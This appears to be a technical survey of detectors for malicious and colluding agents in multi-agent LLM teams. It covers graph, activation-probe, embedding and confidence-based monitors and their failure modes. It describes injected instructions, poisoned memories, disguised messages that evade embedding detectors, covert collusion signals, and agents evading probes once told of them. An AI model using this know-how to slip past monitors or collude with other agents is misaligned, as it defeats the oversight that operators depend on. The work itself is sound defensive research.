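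The main tests used four agents, all connected to one another and without separate roles. With one malicious agent, GUARDIAN's "anomaly detection rate" was 84% on MMLU, 86% on MATH (competition mathematics), 93% on FEVER (checking claims against evidence) and 72% on Biographies. This rate is closer to precision than to recall, because GUARDIAN scores 1 in each round if the agent it picks is anomalous and 0 otherwise, and the rate averages these scores with more weight on early rounds. A separate measure, the share of its flags that were wrong, was 22%, 8%, 21% and 13% on the same four datasets.

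An agent flagged as anomalous isn't necessarily malicious. In one example, four agents calculated how many of 35 marbles were red. GUARDIAN removed a malicious agent that answered 5.95, then an honest one that answered 6, and the other two agreed on the correct answer, 8. Zhou and colleagues count this as a success, which is reasonable if the goal is a right answer. For an operator looking for a saboteur, though, the second removal would be a false accusation.

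Removing agents improved the teams' answers. With GPT-4o and one malicious member, accuracy on MMLU was 70.2% in an ordinary debate and 81.5% with GUARDIAN. However, DyLAN, which selects useful agents and stops when they agree, reached 80.1% without any step to detect attackers. Following the conversation over time also added little. A version of GUARDIAN that used only the current round was 0.3 to 3.8 points less accurate across three datasets and three models.

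Zhou and colleagues also claim to prove that their compression limits how much information passes between agents, and so how far errors can spread. The proof assumes that two messages share no more information with each other than one of them shares with a compressed version of the other. Compression can lose information but can't add any, so the inequality should be reversed. Compressing the detector's copy of the graph also wouldn't change what the agents send each other, so the evidence for GUARDIAN comes only from its experiments.

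### Why the detectors need shared rounds

All four detectors work on teams that act in rounds. In G-Safeguard's experiments, an agent replies only after every agent it reads in that round has finished. BlindGuard and XG-Guard average the whole team's replies, which makes sense only if the replies belong to the same stage of the work. GUARDIAN draws edges from each numbered round to the next.

Suppose the software team works asynchronously, and Coder 1 has delivered four pieces while Coder 5 is still on its first. If the detector compares each agent's latest message, it will compare Coder 1's fourth piece with Coder 5's opening note, and Coder 5 might look suspicious just because it is slow. If the detector instead groups messages sent in the same ten minutes, Coder 5 might be missing from most groups.

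The edges also become unreliable. If Coder 3's note arrives while Reviewer 2 is already writing, the log records that Reviewer 2 received the note before it replied, even though the note didn't affect the reply. A detector would then wrongly treat Reviewer 2 as a carrier or its disagreement with the note as suspicious. Cutting edges "from the next round on" doesn't work either, because there is no next round and Coder 3's earlier messages may still be waiting in other agents' queues.

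Agents can also influence one another without sending messages, for example through a shared file like the one in Cursor's first design. Yang and colleagues point out that an influence can return through memories, summaries and other shared records long after the original exchange. If Coder 1 copies the bad generator from the code store a day later, a graph of messages contains no edge from Coder 3 to Coder 1. Working systems may also reroute messages during a run, which changes the graph.

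Wang and colleagues partly answer this. Their graph can change between rounds, and G-Safeguard can summarize any number of exchanges between two agents. Because it also worked on topologies absent from its training data, they think it reasonable to expect it to handle constantly changing ones. But those topologies stayed fixed during each run, except for the edges that G-Safeguard cut. Zhou and colleagues argue that GUARDIAN suits Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents built with different software communicate, but they still divide the conversation into numbered steps.

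A graph would not need rounds if it had one node per message and linked each message to every message and file its sender had read before writing it. The operator would have to log what each agent reads as well as what it sends, and the detectors would have to be retrained, because they currently score one node per agent in each round.

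## Detecting an agent from the model's internal activity

A detector that judges each agent separately needs neither shared rounds nor a record of who wrote to whom. One way to build such a detector is to examine the model's internal activity while the agent works. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. These contain information that the model leaves out of its reply. Coder 3's note may read like any other coder's, but the model that wrote it was also processing the adversary's instructions.

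### What activations can add to text

The clearest evidence comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which took two models trained to have different hidden goals and had both deny the same goal. The denial was a lie from only one of them, so the text was no help in identifying the lie. A probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

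The advantage of probes is much smaller when the harm is visible in an agent's actions. In tests where some agents slipped a hidden side task into their ordinary work, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

Activations may also give an earlier warning. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) uses them to predict, before an agent takes the decisive step, whether it will deceive.

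In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) applied probes to whole teams, scoring each agent and combining the scores to decide whether some members were colluding. In a blackjack game where the colluders signalled through innocent-looking public messages, the best way of combining scores reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on each of four open models. Language models that read the transcripts failed unless they had examples of the signals. The probes were trained on agents instructed to collude, and they worked only partly on agents that began colluding without being told to.

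Besides access to the activations, the defender needs software that copies them out as the agent writes, and examples of honest work for comparison.

### How AcMAS measures an unusual activation

AcMAS, the detector of Xu and colleagues, needs no graph and no trained classifier. It works in five steps:

1. Run the team on honest work. For each reply, take the final layer's activation at the last token. That token can draw on everything before it, so its activation serves as a summary of what the agent read and wrote.
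2. Divide each activation by its length, so that only its direction counts.
3. Average the results into a prototype of honest work.
4. For each new reply, measure the cosine distance between its activation and the prototype.
5. Flag the agent if the distance is above 0.12.

With h for an activation and M honest examples, the prototype μ and the distance δ are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{h_m}{\lVert h_m\rVert}, \qquad \delta_i = 1-\cos(h_i,\mu)$$

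Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose two honest replies have the activations (4, 3) and (6, 8). Their lengths are 5 and 10, so they become (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the prototype is (0.7, 0.7). Three new replies then score as follows:

| Agent | Activation | Divided by its length | Cosine with prototype | Distance | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
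| Coder 4 | (1.2, 0.5) | (0.92, 0.38) | 0.925 | 0.075 | No |
| Coder 3 | (4.0, 0.9) | (0.98, 0.22) | 0.845 | 0.155 | Yes |
| Tester | (0.9, 4.0) | (0.22, 0.98) | 0.845 | 0.155 | Yes |

A distance of 0.12 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. Coder 3 and the tester both lie 32 degrees from the prototype, on opposite sides. If the tester is honest and just does a different kind of work, AcMAS cannot detect this, because it measures how far an activation has moved but not in which direction.

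In synchronous teams, AcMAS updates the prototype after each round, giving 70% of the weight to the old prototype and 30% to the agents that passed the last check. In asynchronous teams, the prototype stays fixed, and AcMAS checks each agent whenever it replies.

### Results on five attacks

Xu and colleagues ran the main comparison on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Two of the five attacks placed false instructions in CommonsenseQA and GSM8K tasks, in the same format and style as harmless questions. One falsified tool results, using a dataset called InjecAgent. The other two put false memories into tasks from PoisonRAG and HotPotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. Averaging the published results over the five attacks gives:

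| Detector | F1, synchronous | F1, asynchronous | False positive rate, synchronous | False positive rate, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| PREM | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| TAM | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

TAM, like PREM, is a general-purpose graph detector. In their abstract, Xu and colleagues compare AcMAS with a baseline of 0.72 in synchronous teams and 0.38 in asynchronous ones. The first figure is close to G-Safeguard's mean, but the second is the average of the two main rivals, G-Safeguard (0.43) and BlindGuard (0.33). In asynchronous teams, AcMAS leads that average by 0.55 and G-Safeguard, the better of the two, by 0.50.

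F1 also varied much more across runs for G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, with standard deviations between 0.27 and 0.33, than for AcMAS, with 0.03 to 0.04. G-Safeguard's mean F1 on CommonsenseQA was 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.33, so it probably worked very well in some runs and failed in others.

The asynchronous results support the view that graph detectors need shared rounds, but they are a weak comparison. In a separate test described below, AcMAS flagged every honest agent and still scored an F1 of 0.49, higher than any graph detector scored in asynchronous teams. TAM's AUROC was 0.17 to 0.18 on four of the five attacks. Reversing its ranking would have given about 0.82 and beaten G-Safeguard, which suggests that the graph detectors were badly matched to the data.

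Unlike its rivals, AcMAS uses activations instead of text and doesn't use a graph, so it is hard to say how much of its lead comes from the activations. A useful control would apply the same prototype and distance to ordinary text embeddings.

The high F1 scores depend on how common the attackers were. The published error rates imply that between a third and a half of the scored cases were malicious. AcMAS has about the same error rates as the example detector with 95% recall, so most of its flags would also be wrong if attackers were rare.

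### Threshold, layer and honest examples

On the attacks tested, AcMAS's threshold did not have to be exact. F1 was highest at a threshold of 0.12 and stayed above 0.92 between 0.10 and 0.14. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 raised the false positive rate to 12%, and raising it to 0.16 made AcMAS miss 15% of malicious cases.

Xu and colleagues chose the threshold by maximizing F1 on labelled attacks. The detector as a whole therefore depends on known attacks, even though the prototype needs only honest examples. An operator who expects attacks to be rarer than in the labelled data would want a higher threshold.

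The choice of layer made a large difference on HotPotQA. F1 was 0.95 with the final layer, 0.86 with layers 10 to 14 and 0.71 with layers 1 to 4. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the richer meaning that later layers represent. The final layer is also the closest to the text, because the model chooses its next word from it.

Stopping the updates to the prototype lowered F1 on the same synchronous task from 0.95 to 0.87. But in asynchronous teams, where the prototype never changes, AcMAS scored 0.93 on HotPotQA. Xu and colleagues don't explain why a fixed prototype did better in what should be the harder setting.

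AcMAS needs few honest examples. F1 rose sharply between 5 and 20 recorded runs and levelled off at around 50, where it was within 0.03 of the result with 100. Each model needs its own prototype, because the activations of different models aren't comparable. Accuracy was above 97% on four open-weight models and in teams of 8 to 80 agents, but in every test all agents on a team used the same model.

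### A-Trust: watching how a reader responds

A-Trust also looks inside a model, but the model belongs to a reader of the message, not its author. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, based it on attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. For each head, A-Trust measures how much weight the last token gives to the message:

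$$a_h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i^{(l,h)}\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here α is the weight that head h in layer l gives to token i of the message, n is the number of tokens in the message and L is the number of layers. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, each message becomes 32 numbers, one for each head position in a layer.

Six simple classifiers then use these numbers to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. He and colleagues trained them on more than 20,000 messages, where each bad message had exactly one of these faults. A-Trust blocks a message if any of the six scores passes its threshold.

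In small teams with chain, tree and fully connected topologies, A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages. It also flagged 7% to 10% of messages in tasks that the team solved correctly without an attack. Asking a language model to rate the same six qualities caught only 50% to 68% of malicious messages, so the attention of the model reading a message evidently contains information that the model doesn't use in its ratings.

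A-Trust needs only the internal activity of the model reading a message, so it can check messages from closed models. When the agents ran GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B read their messages, A-Trust caught 79% to 88% of the malicious ones. But it can't detect anything about the sending agent that the text doesn't show. If two agents send the same denial in the same context, A-Trust gives both the same score, even if one of them is lying.

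Its weakest test, the one for factual errors, is the one that Coder 3 is most likely to fail. The weak code generator is relevant and its note is clear, well written and consistent, but the claim that the codes are secure is false. On He and colleagues' own dataset, the factual classifier caught 91% of false messages but also flagged 33% of the others. The other five classifiers wrongly flagged only 2% to 10%. He and colleagues therefore send uncertain cases to a second model that can search the web. A search may settle a question about physics, but it is unlikely to show whether code that Coder 3 has just written is secure.

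A-Trust also keeps a record for each agent and labels an agent malicious if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 tasks broke a rule. This found every malicious agent in the tests and flagged none in clean runs. However, a coder that tampers with one piece of work in twenty would stay far below 80%. He and colleagues argue that the message check would stop such an agent's harmful messages and that its violations would add up, but they didn't test this.

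### Does an unusual activation mean a malicious agent?

AcMAS flags agents whose activations differ from those of honest agents, but many things besides a harmful aim can cause a difference. In Xu and colleagues' published example of a false-memory attack, the attackers had different standing instructions from the honest agents, including an order to persuade the others. A detector could identify the attackers by recognizing those instructions, whether or not the agents followed them.

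Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this directly. They had committees of three to eight agents choose between two options. Some members received a secret instruction to steer the committee towards the worse option. Others received the same instruction along with a sentence telling them that they had decided to refuse. As the code for AcMAS wasn't available, Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt its detection step. It flagged the following shares of agents:

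| Agents | Extra instruction | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders | Steer the committee towards the worse option | 88% |
| Refusers | The same, with a note that they had decided against it | 85% |
| Honest coordinators | Compare evidence in private, then judge independently | 76% |
| Ordinary members | None | 19% |

The AUROC was 0.93 for distinguishing colluders from ordinary members but only 0.57 for distinguishing colluders from refusers. A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, message count and committee size reached 0.88 on the first comparison, so separating colluders from ordinary members is a fairly easy test.

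The rebuilt version also flagged a larger share of ordinary members than the 4% to 7% of honest agents flagged in the original experiments, so it may be a poorer detector. But that wouldn't explain why refusers looked so much like colluders. A flag on a refuser is still useful to an operator who wants to know whether an adversary has reached the team, but it is a bad reason to remove the refuser. The result for honest coordinators is more worrying, because an operator might well privately ask Reviewer 2 to look closely at security.

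Activations carry some information about what an agent has decided. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents a free choice whether to collude and trained a probe to tell those who joined from those who refused. With the secret instruction removed from the context, the probe still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, but it caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a false positive rate of 1%. They also trained a collusive goal into a model instead of stating it in an instruction. A different probe separated the resulting agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its existing threshold it raised false alarms in 21% to 28% of honest runs.

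AcMAS can fail when the team's work changes. Xu and colleagues built a prototype from 100 honest runs on commonsense questions and then used it on the tool tasks, where it flagged every honest agent. Adding 100 honest runs of the new work made no difference, but adding 200 lowered the false positive rate to 0.16, and adding 300 lowered it to 0.07. The change from commonsense questions to PoisonRAG needed fewer added runs, with 100 lowering the rate from 1.00 to 0.19. Xu and colleagues say that an operator who knows the work has changed can discard the old prototype and compute a new one from 50 to 100 runs. This takes few runs, but someone has to notice the change and make sure that the new runs are honest.

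Unusual roles are a milder version of the same problem. Xu and colleagues' asynchronous teams had specialized members, and AcMAS flagged only 5% to 7% of the honest ones, so different roles cause few false alarms if the honest examples cover them. A role the examples don't cover is riskier. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in activation space linked to a model's usual assistant persona. It finds that a model can drift along this direction in some ordinary conversations, as well as when someone deliberately pushes it.

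Training on honest cases that resemble attacks can reduce false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes for detecting hostile instructions in tool results, using six open models, including gpt-oss-20b. Probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of conversations that matched attacks except that the hostile instruction was missing, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such cases to the training data as honest examples cut these rates to 17% and 11%. False alarms also fell in applications the probes hadn't seen, but the share of plainly worded attacks caught there at the default threshold dropped from 95% to 58%. AcMAS can't use such examples this way because it has only an average of honest work and can't learn which differences to ignore.

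An adversary may also adapt to the detector. Xu and colleagues leave this problem open, but argue that shifting the prototype would be difficult because the attacker would have to move it gradually while passing every check. They suggest letting only agents classified as honest update the prototype. Their published update rule already does this, but it doesn't help when the detector misses an attacker. After five rounds, the original prototype's weight falls to 17% (0.7⁵), and the rest comes from agents that AcMAS passed.

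Mohsin and Rahman tested evasion on one of their own probes, not on AcMAS. The probe caught 87% of collusion attempts under normal conditions, 71% when the agents knew it was monitoring them, and 55% when the colluders were also told to evade it. Much of the drop came from a general fall in the probe's scores, which a new threshold could largely correct. Agents trained to evade the probe might succeed more often, but Mohsin and Rahman didn't test any.

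AcMAS is meant for agents that run on local models. Only the companies that host closed models can monitor those models' activations, and Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic already uses probes to look for hostile instructions in tool results across many of its products. Monitoring by the host doesn't help an operator who adds another company's specialist agent to the software team. If that company is the adversary, it also controls the machine that would have to report the activations.

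## When malicious messages look like honest ones

An operator who can't read an agent's activations has to judge it by its messages. Detectors that use text embeddings need the embeddings of malicious messages to differ from those of honest ones. BlindGuard looks for outliers, and G-Safeguard learns a boundary between malicious and honest messages. But if Coder 3 writes in the same style as the other coders, gives similar reasons and is wrong about one thing, its message's embedding may be as close to an honest coder's as two honest coders' embeddings are to each other.

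### Separability

Separability measures how far malicious messages lie from honest ones in the space that the detector uses. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, define it as the share of malicious messages that lie at least a distance c from every honest message:

$$\text{Sep}(c) = \Pr\big(\text{dist}(h_a, \mathcal{S}_B) \ge c\big)$$

Here h_a is the embedding of a random malicious message, S_B is the set of embeddings that honest messages can have, and dist is the distance to the nearest member of that set. If 90 of 100 malicious messages lie at least 0.3 from every honest one, Sep(0.3) is 0.9.

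How easily malicious messages can be separated from honest ones depends on the embedding as well as the attack. An embedding that mostly reflects topic and tone places a true note and a false note about the same generator close together.

Zhang and colleagues argue that malicious and honest messages were easy to tell apart in earlier tests because the attackers pushed their answer insistently, while honest agents wrote short statements about the task. A detector could do well in such tests just by recognizing a style. The conspicuous phrases that XG-Guard highlighted are consistent with this explanation.

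### The acceptance-region theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that a detector must accept any message close enough to an honest one. The theorem has three premises:

1. The detector gives each embedding h a score s(h). It accepts the message if the score is at least 0 and flags it otherwise.
2. The score changes by at most L per unit of distance.
3. Every honest message scores at least γ, which is greater than 0.

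It follows that the detector accepts every message within γ/L of an honest one. To prove this, take a message h that lies at most γ/L from an honest message b. Then

$$s(h) \;\ge\; s(b) - L\lVert h-b\rVert \;\ge\; \gamma - L\cdot\frac{\gamma}{L} \;=\; 0$$

The first step uses the second premise, and the next uses the third.

Suppose the lowest honest score is 0.6 and L is 3, so γ/L is 0.2. A malicious message 0.15 away from an honest one scores at least 0.6 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.15, so the detector accepts it. A message 0.5 away could score as low as −0.9, so the detector may or may not flag it.

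Training on conspicuous attacks can make the accepted region large. The simplest detector draws a straight boundary, and training tends to place it midway between the nearest honest and malicious examples. If these are 0.4 apart, the boundary lies 0.2 from the honest ones, and the training data gives no reason to move it closer. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a large γ, but only the ratio γ/L matters, because doubling every score doubles both γ and L without changing any of the detector's decisions.

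The theorem doesn't show that an accepted message can do harm, since an exact copy of an honest message meets the condition and is harmless. A harmful message has to differ from honest ones, and that difference might put it outside the accepted region. The theorem also doesn't show how large that region is in practice, and Zhang and colleagues don't measure γ or L for any real detector.

The premises also fit real detectors imperfectly. The third premise rules out false alarms, but every detector described so far has raised some. The proof still works for any honest message that scores at least γ. G-Safeguard scores an agent only after mixing in its neighbours' embeddings. For such a detector, the theorem applies to the mixed embeddings, so two messages with nearly the same text can get different scores in different parts of the team.

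The theorem applies to activations as well as text. AcMAS measures the cosine distance between an activation and a prototype, and this distance changes by no more than the normalized activation moves. AcMAS's threshold is 0.12, so if an honest activation is 0.05 from the prototype, AcMAS also accepts every activation within 0.07 of that honest one after normalization. However, an adversary can choose an agent's words directly but its activations only indirectly.

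### How the detectors did

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, messages written to resemble honest ones largely defeated detectors based on text embeddings. Teams using LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 65.0% of MMLU questions correctly when there was no attack. An undisguised attack lowered accuracy to 21.4%, and G-Safeguard, one of these detectors, raised it to 42.4%. Three disguised attacks lowered accuracy to 38.8% on average, and G-Safeguard raised it only to 39.3%. The disguised attacks were therefore much less harmful than the undisguised one without a defence, but slightly more harmful with G-Safeguard in place.

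The distances between messages help explain this. The average cosine distance between a malicious message and an honest one was 0.236 in the undisguised attack and 0.156 to 0.205 in the disguised ones. Honest messages that favoured the same answer were about 0.11 apart, but during the disguised attacks, those that favoured different answers were 0.152 to 0.239 apart. In two of the three attacks, malicious messages were closer to honest ones than disagreeing honest messages were to each other. A tighter boundary would therefore start to flag honest agents that disagree. These figures are averages over pairs of messages, not distances to the nearest honest message, so they don't give Sep(c).

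Zhang and colleagues tested only G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN. XG-Guard might do better when the harm lies in a few words, because Pan and colleagues added token embeddings to it for that case.

### Filtering by confidence

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose uses the probabilities with which a model chose its words. At each position t in a message, the model gives every possible token v a probability p. The entropy H measures how evenly the model spread its probability, and U averages the k highest entropies in the message:

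$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v), \qquad U = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} H_{(j)}$$

H is about 0.06 if the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, and 1.39 if it gives four tokens 25% each. Most tokens in any text are easy to predict, so an average over the whole message would hide the few uncertain ones. A high U means low confidence.

The defence can either hold back a message whose confidence score is below a threshold, or deliver the message with its score and instruct the readers to give uncertain messages less weight. The second option loses less information but depends on the readers following the instruction.

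The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three disguised attacks. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | Questions | No attack or defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, G-Safeguard | Attack, GUARDIAN | Attack, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | MMLU | 65.0 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 32.6 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 87.2 | 58.6 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 77.7 |
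| LLaMA-3.1-8B | BBH | 67.0 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 20.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU | 79.0 | 68.1 | 66.9 | 64.9 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 91.2 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | BBH | 88.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 80.3 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MMLU | 76.4 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 93.2 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 82.4 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | BBH | 73.0 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

The confidence defence did best in all nine rows. With LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, it recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the attacks. In seven rows, teams were less accurate with GUARDIAN than with no defence, probably because it removed honest agents. But one embedding detector, G-Safeguard, came within about a point of the confidence defence with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K.

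The confidence defence's benefit varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. With LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, it raised accuracy by 26 points against one disguised attack but by only 9 and 7 points against the other two. Where it gained 7 points, it beat G-Safeguard by less than 3. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the embedding detectors, because Zhang and colleagues designed the attacks to evade embeddings rather than a confidence filter.

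### Confidence is not honesty

Token probabilities measure how predictable a text was to the model that wrote it, not whether the text is true or the agent is malicious. In these tests, the malicious agents ran the same model as the honest ones and had to defend a wrong answer. A model that would otherwise have given the right answer may well assign lower probabilities to its words when it argues for a wrong one. If this explains the signal, the filter partly detects wrong answers and, like SentinelNet, may miss a malicious agent that only prolongs the work.

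The filter could also silence the agent that notices the problem. Suppose Reviewer 2 suspects Coder 3's generator but has never seen that code library. Reviewer 2's warning could easily have a lower confidence score than Coder 3's tidy note.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, show why a single confidence score can mislead. They asked models how likely each answer was to be correct (belief) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (commitment). When the models gave deceptive answers, they reported more commitment than belief. Low reported belief was a good warning sign, with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the models were told to state falsehoods and up to 0.89 when they deceived without being told to. High commitment made deception more effective. Human readers shown two deceptive answers said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment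 in 78% of comparisons.

An agent's reported belief in its answers can also fail to reveal that it is malicious. Asad and colleagues also tested models trained to have a backdoor, some of which reported high belief in their false answers. An adversary who trains an agent, rather than just instructing it, might therefore get past a check based on reported belief.

The confidence defence also needs token probabilities from the model that wrote the message. Some providers return these with the text, so the defence can work with some closed models that AcMAS can't. But an adversary that runs the agent on its own machine controls the probabilities the defender receives, just as it would control the activations.

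### Why the evidence fades

Even a good signal can weaken as the team talks, because honest agents start to repeat the false content. Suppose a detector scores an agent 1 if it makes a certain false claim and 0 otherwise. The malicious agent always makes the claim, and a share q of the honest agents repeats it. A random honest agent then scores lower than the malicious one with probability 1 − q and ties with it with probability q. Since ties count half, the AUROC is

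$$(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}q = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}$$

It starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, or guessing, when every honest agent repeats the claim.

*From Spark to Fire* gives an equation for the spread of false claims, which shows how quickly this could happen. When Xie and colleagues fitted it to fully connected teams, the chance β that one exposure convinces an agent was 0.37, and the chance δ that an agent drops the claim was 0.025. For chains, β was 0.92 and δ was 0.005. The table applies these values to a team of ten in which one malicious agent never drops the claim. In the chain, that agent comes first.

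| Round | Honest agents repeating the claim, fully connected | AUROC | Honest agents repeating the claim, chain | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.82 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 87% | 0.57 | 20% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.51 | 31% | 0.85 |

The evidence lasts longer in the chain because the claim can advance by only one agent per round, even though each exposure is far more convincing there. The calculation is only a rough guide, since β may differ in larger teams.

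Zhang and colleagues measured a similar decline. Without filtering, the score for how well confidence separated malicious from honest agents (apparently an AUROC) fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.66 in the second and 0.55 in the third. The score for embeddings fell from 0.60 to 0.50. When the defence held back low-confidence messages from the start, the score for confidence fell only from 0.84 to 0.75. For undisguised attacks, both scores stayed at 0.86 or higher, with or without filtering.

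They also compared topologies by the first round when the AUROC fell below a set threshold. In the random teams, each possible link existed with the probability shown.

| Topology | First round below the threshold | Final attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% of links | 3 | 16% |
| Chain | 3 | 18% |
| Random, 30% of links | 2 | 21% |
| Star | 2 | 22% |
| Random, 50% of links | 2 | 28% |
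| Random, 70% of links | 1 | 37% |
| Random, 90% of links | 1 | 41% |
| Fully connected | 1 | 48% |

In the densest teams, the signal was already below the threshold in the first round. The success rates depend on more than detection, because a malicious agent with more links also reaches more colleagues. Having fewer links limits this reach, but it also limits collaboration. With 10% of the links, an agent in a team of ten reads messages from fewer than one colleague on average.

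Honest agents can also become more certain of a false claim as they repeat it. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents that split four to three on a question about spiders, with stated confidences between 0.55 and 0.63. By the third round they had settled on the wrong answer, and one agent had gone from 0.63 confidence in the right answer to 0.80 in the wrong one. A filter that favors confident messages would do little to stop the error by then.

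Repetition doesn't always make errors worse, however. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed unsupported claims through chains of three agents that refined one another's answers. The paper's score for such claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. These were ordinary errors that no agent was trying to preserve, but the result suggests that fading is less of a problem in teams whose members correct what they read.

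### Colluding agents

Some harm is visible only when several messages are considered together. Suppose Coder 3 and Reviewer 2 both serve the adversary. Coder 3 delivers a weak generator, which looks like a mistake, and Reviewer 2 approves it, which looks like an oversight. One sign that they are working together would be that Reviewer 2 misses flaws in Coder 3's work much more often than in Coder 4's.

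Rose and colleagues therefore test the team as a whole, to decide whether any group of two or more agents is colluding. They count a group as colluding if its members have communicated, directly or through others, and all take the harmful action. They don't require that the communication caused the action, because checking that would mean running the task again with messages removed. By this definition, two honest coders who talk and then make the same harmful mistake also count as colluding.

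A team of ten contains 1,013 possible groups of two or more. Mohsin and Rahman avoid checking them all by giving each agent a suspicion score x and looking for the group C that stands out most from the rest:

$$S(C)=\frac{\bar{x}_C-\bar{x}_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{1/|C|+1/|\text{rest}|}}$$

For any given size, the group that stands out most consists of the agents with the highest scores, so a team of ten needs only nine comparisons, one for each group size. Suppose three colluders score 1.5 each and seven honest agents score 0. The three together have S = 2.17, while any one of them alone has S = 1.11. But honest scores also vary, and if their standard deviation is 1, the group with the highest S in an all-honest team of ten will typically have an S above 2. The operator therefore has to set the threshold by running the same search on clean runs.

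#### Results at a fixed false positive rate

Collusion detectors look much weaker when false alarms have to be rare. Rose and colleagues trained their probes, which read activations, on committee discussions and tested them on other tasks, such as sabotaged code reviews. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best method caught 38% of collusion. In the blackjack game with hidden signals, the same method caught all the collusion, while Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games from the transcripts, even with examples to learn from. But the test had only 20 clean blackjack games, too few to establish a false positive rate of 1%.

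Mohsin and Rahman tested detectors on committees of AI agents that discussed a choice for four rounds and then voted. They used 1,900 clean or harmless runs to set the detection thresholds and tested the detectors on 1,000 collusion attempts. At a false positive rate of 1%, text classifiers caught 18% to 20% of the attempts before the vote, and two language models acting as judges caught 10% and 25%. If one run in a hundred involved collusion, only a fifth of the better judge's alarms would be correct.

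Detection was much less accurate before the agents voted than after. A rule that flagged any run with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it caught no colluders beforehand because there were no votes to check. The language-model judges had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. A published score from finished runs may therefore show only that the detector can recognize harm once it has happened.

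Text monitors did badly partly because the colluders often said nothing incriminating. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the group's option before the vote, though these attempts succeeded less often and made up only 19% of successes. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that knew which option every agent had favoured in every round, and it caught just 5% of attempts. They treat this as an upper bound on what a monitor could find from public positions alone. Their text classifiers and judges caught more, so the wording must contain evidence beyond the positions.

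In a second set of tests, closer to the software team, review boards decided whether to merge code with a hidden flaw, and the colluders wanted it approved. In 52% of attempts, none of the colluders publicly argued for approval. The classifier that knew everyone's position did better here, catching 36%.

A probe trained on activations caught 86% of attempts on the committee task and 87% on code review. It also identified the colluding group before the committee voted, without being given the number of colluders. But like the rebuilt AcMAS, it mostly detected which agents had received the secret instruction. Without that instruction in the context, its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The threshold also had to be reset for new tasks, since one set for 1% false alarms on one task gave 2.5% or 4.0% on the other.

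Collusion is even harder to detect when nobody instructed the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues tested their probes in a set-up like the one at Stanford and Georgia Tech, where agents approved each other's work without the full log. At least one agent did this in 229 of 480 rounds, but the agents openly said so in only two of those rounds. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Rose and colleagues caution that some of these agents may have used poor judgment rather than colluded on purpose.

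#### A limit on any detector that reads only behaviour

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, gives an upper limit on what such a detector can catch. It applies to any detector that sees only messages, tool calls and timing, however clever it is. If α is the false positive rate and ε is the relative entropy between honest and colluding behaviour (a measure of how different they are statistically), then

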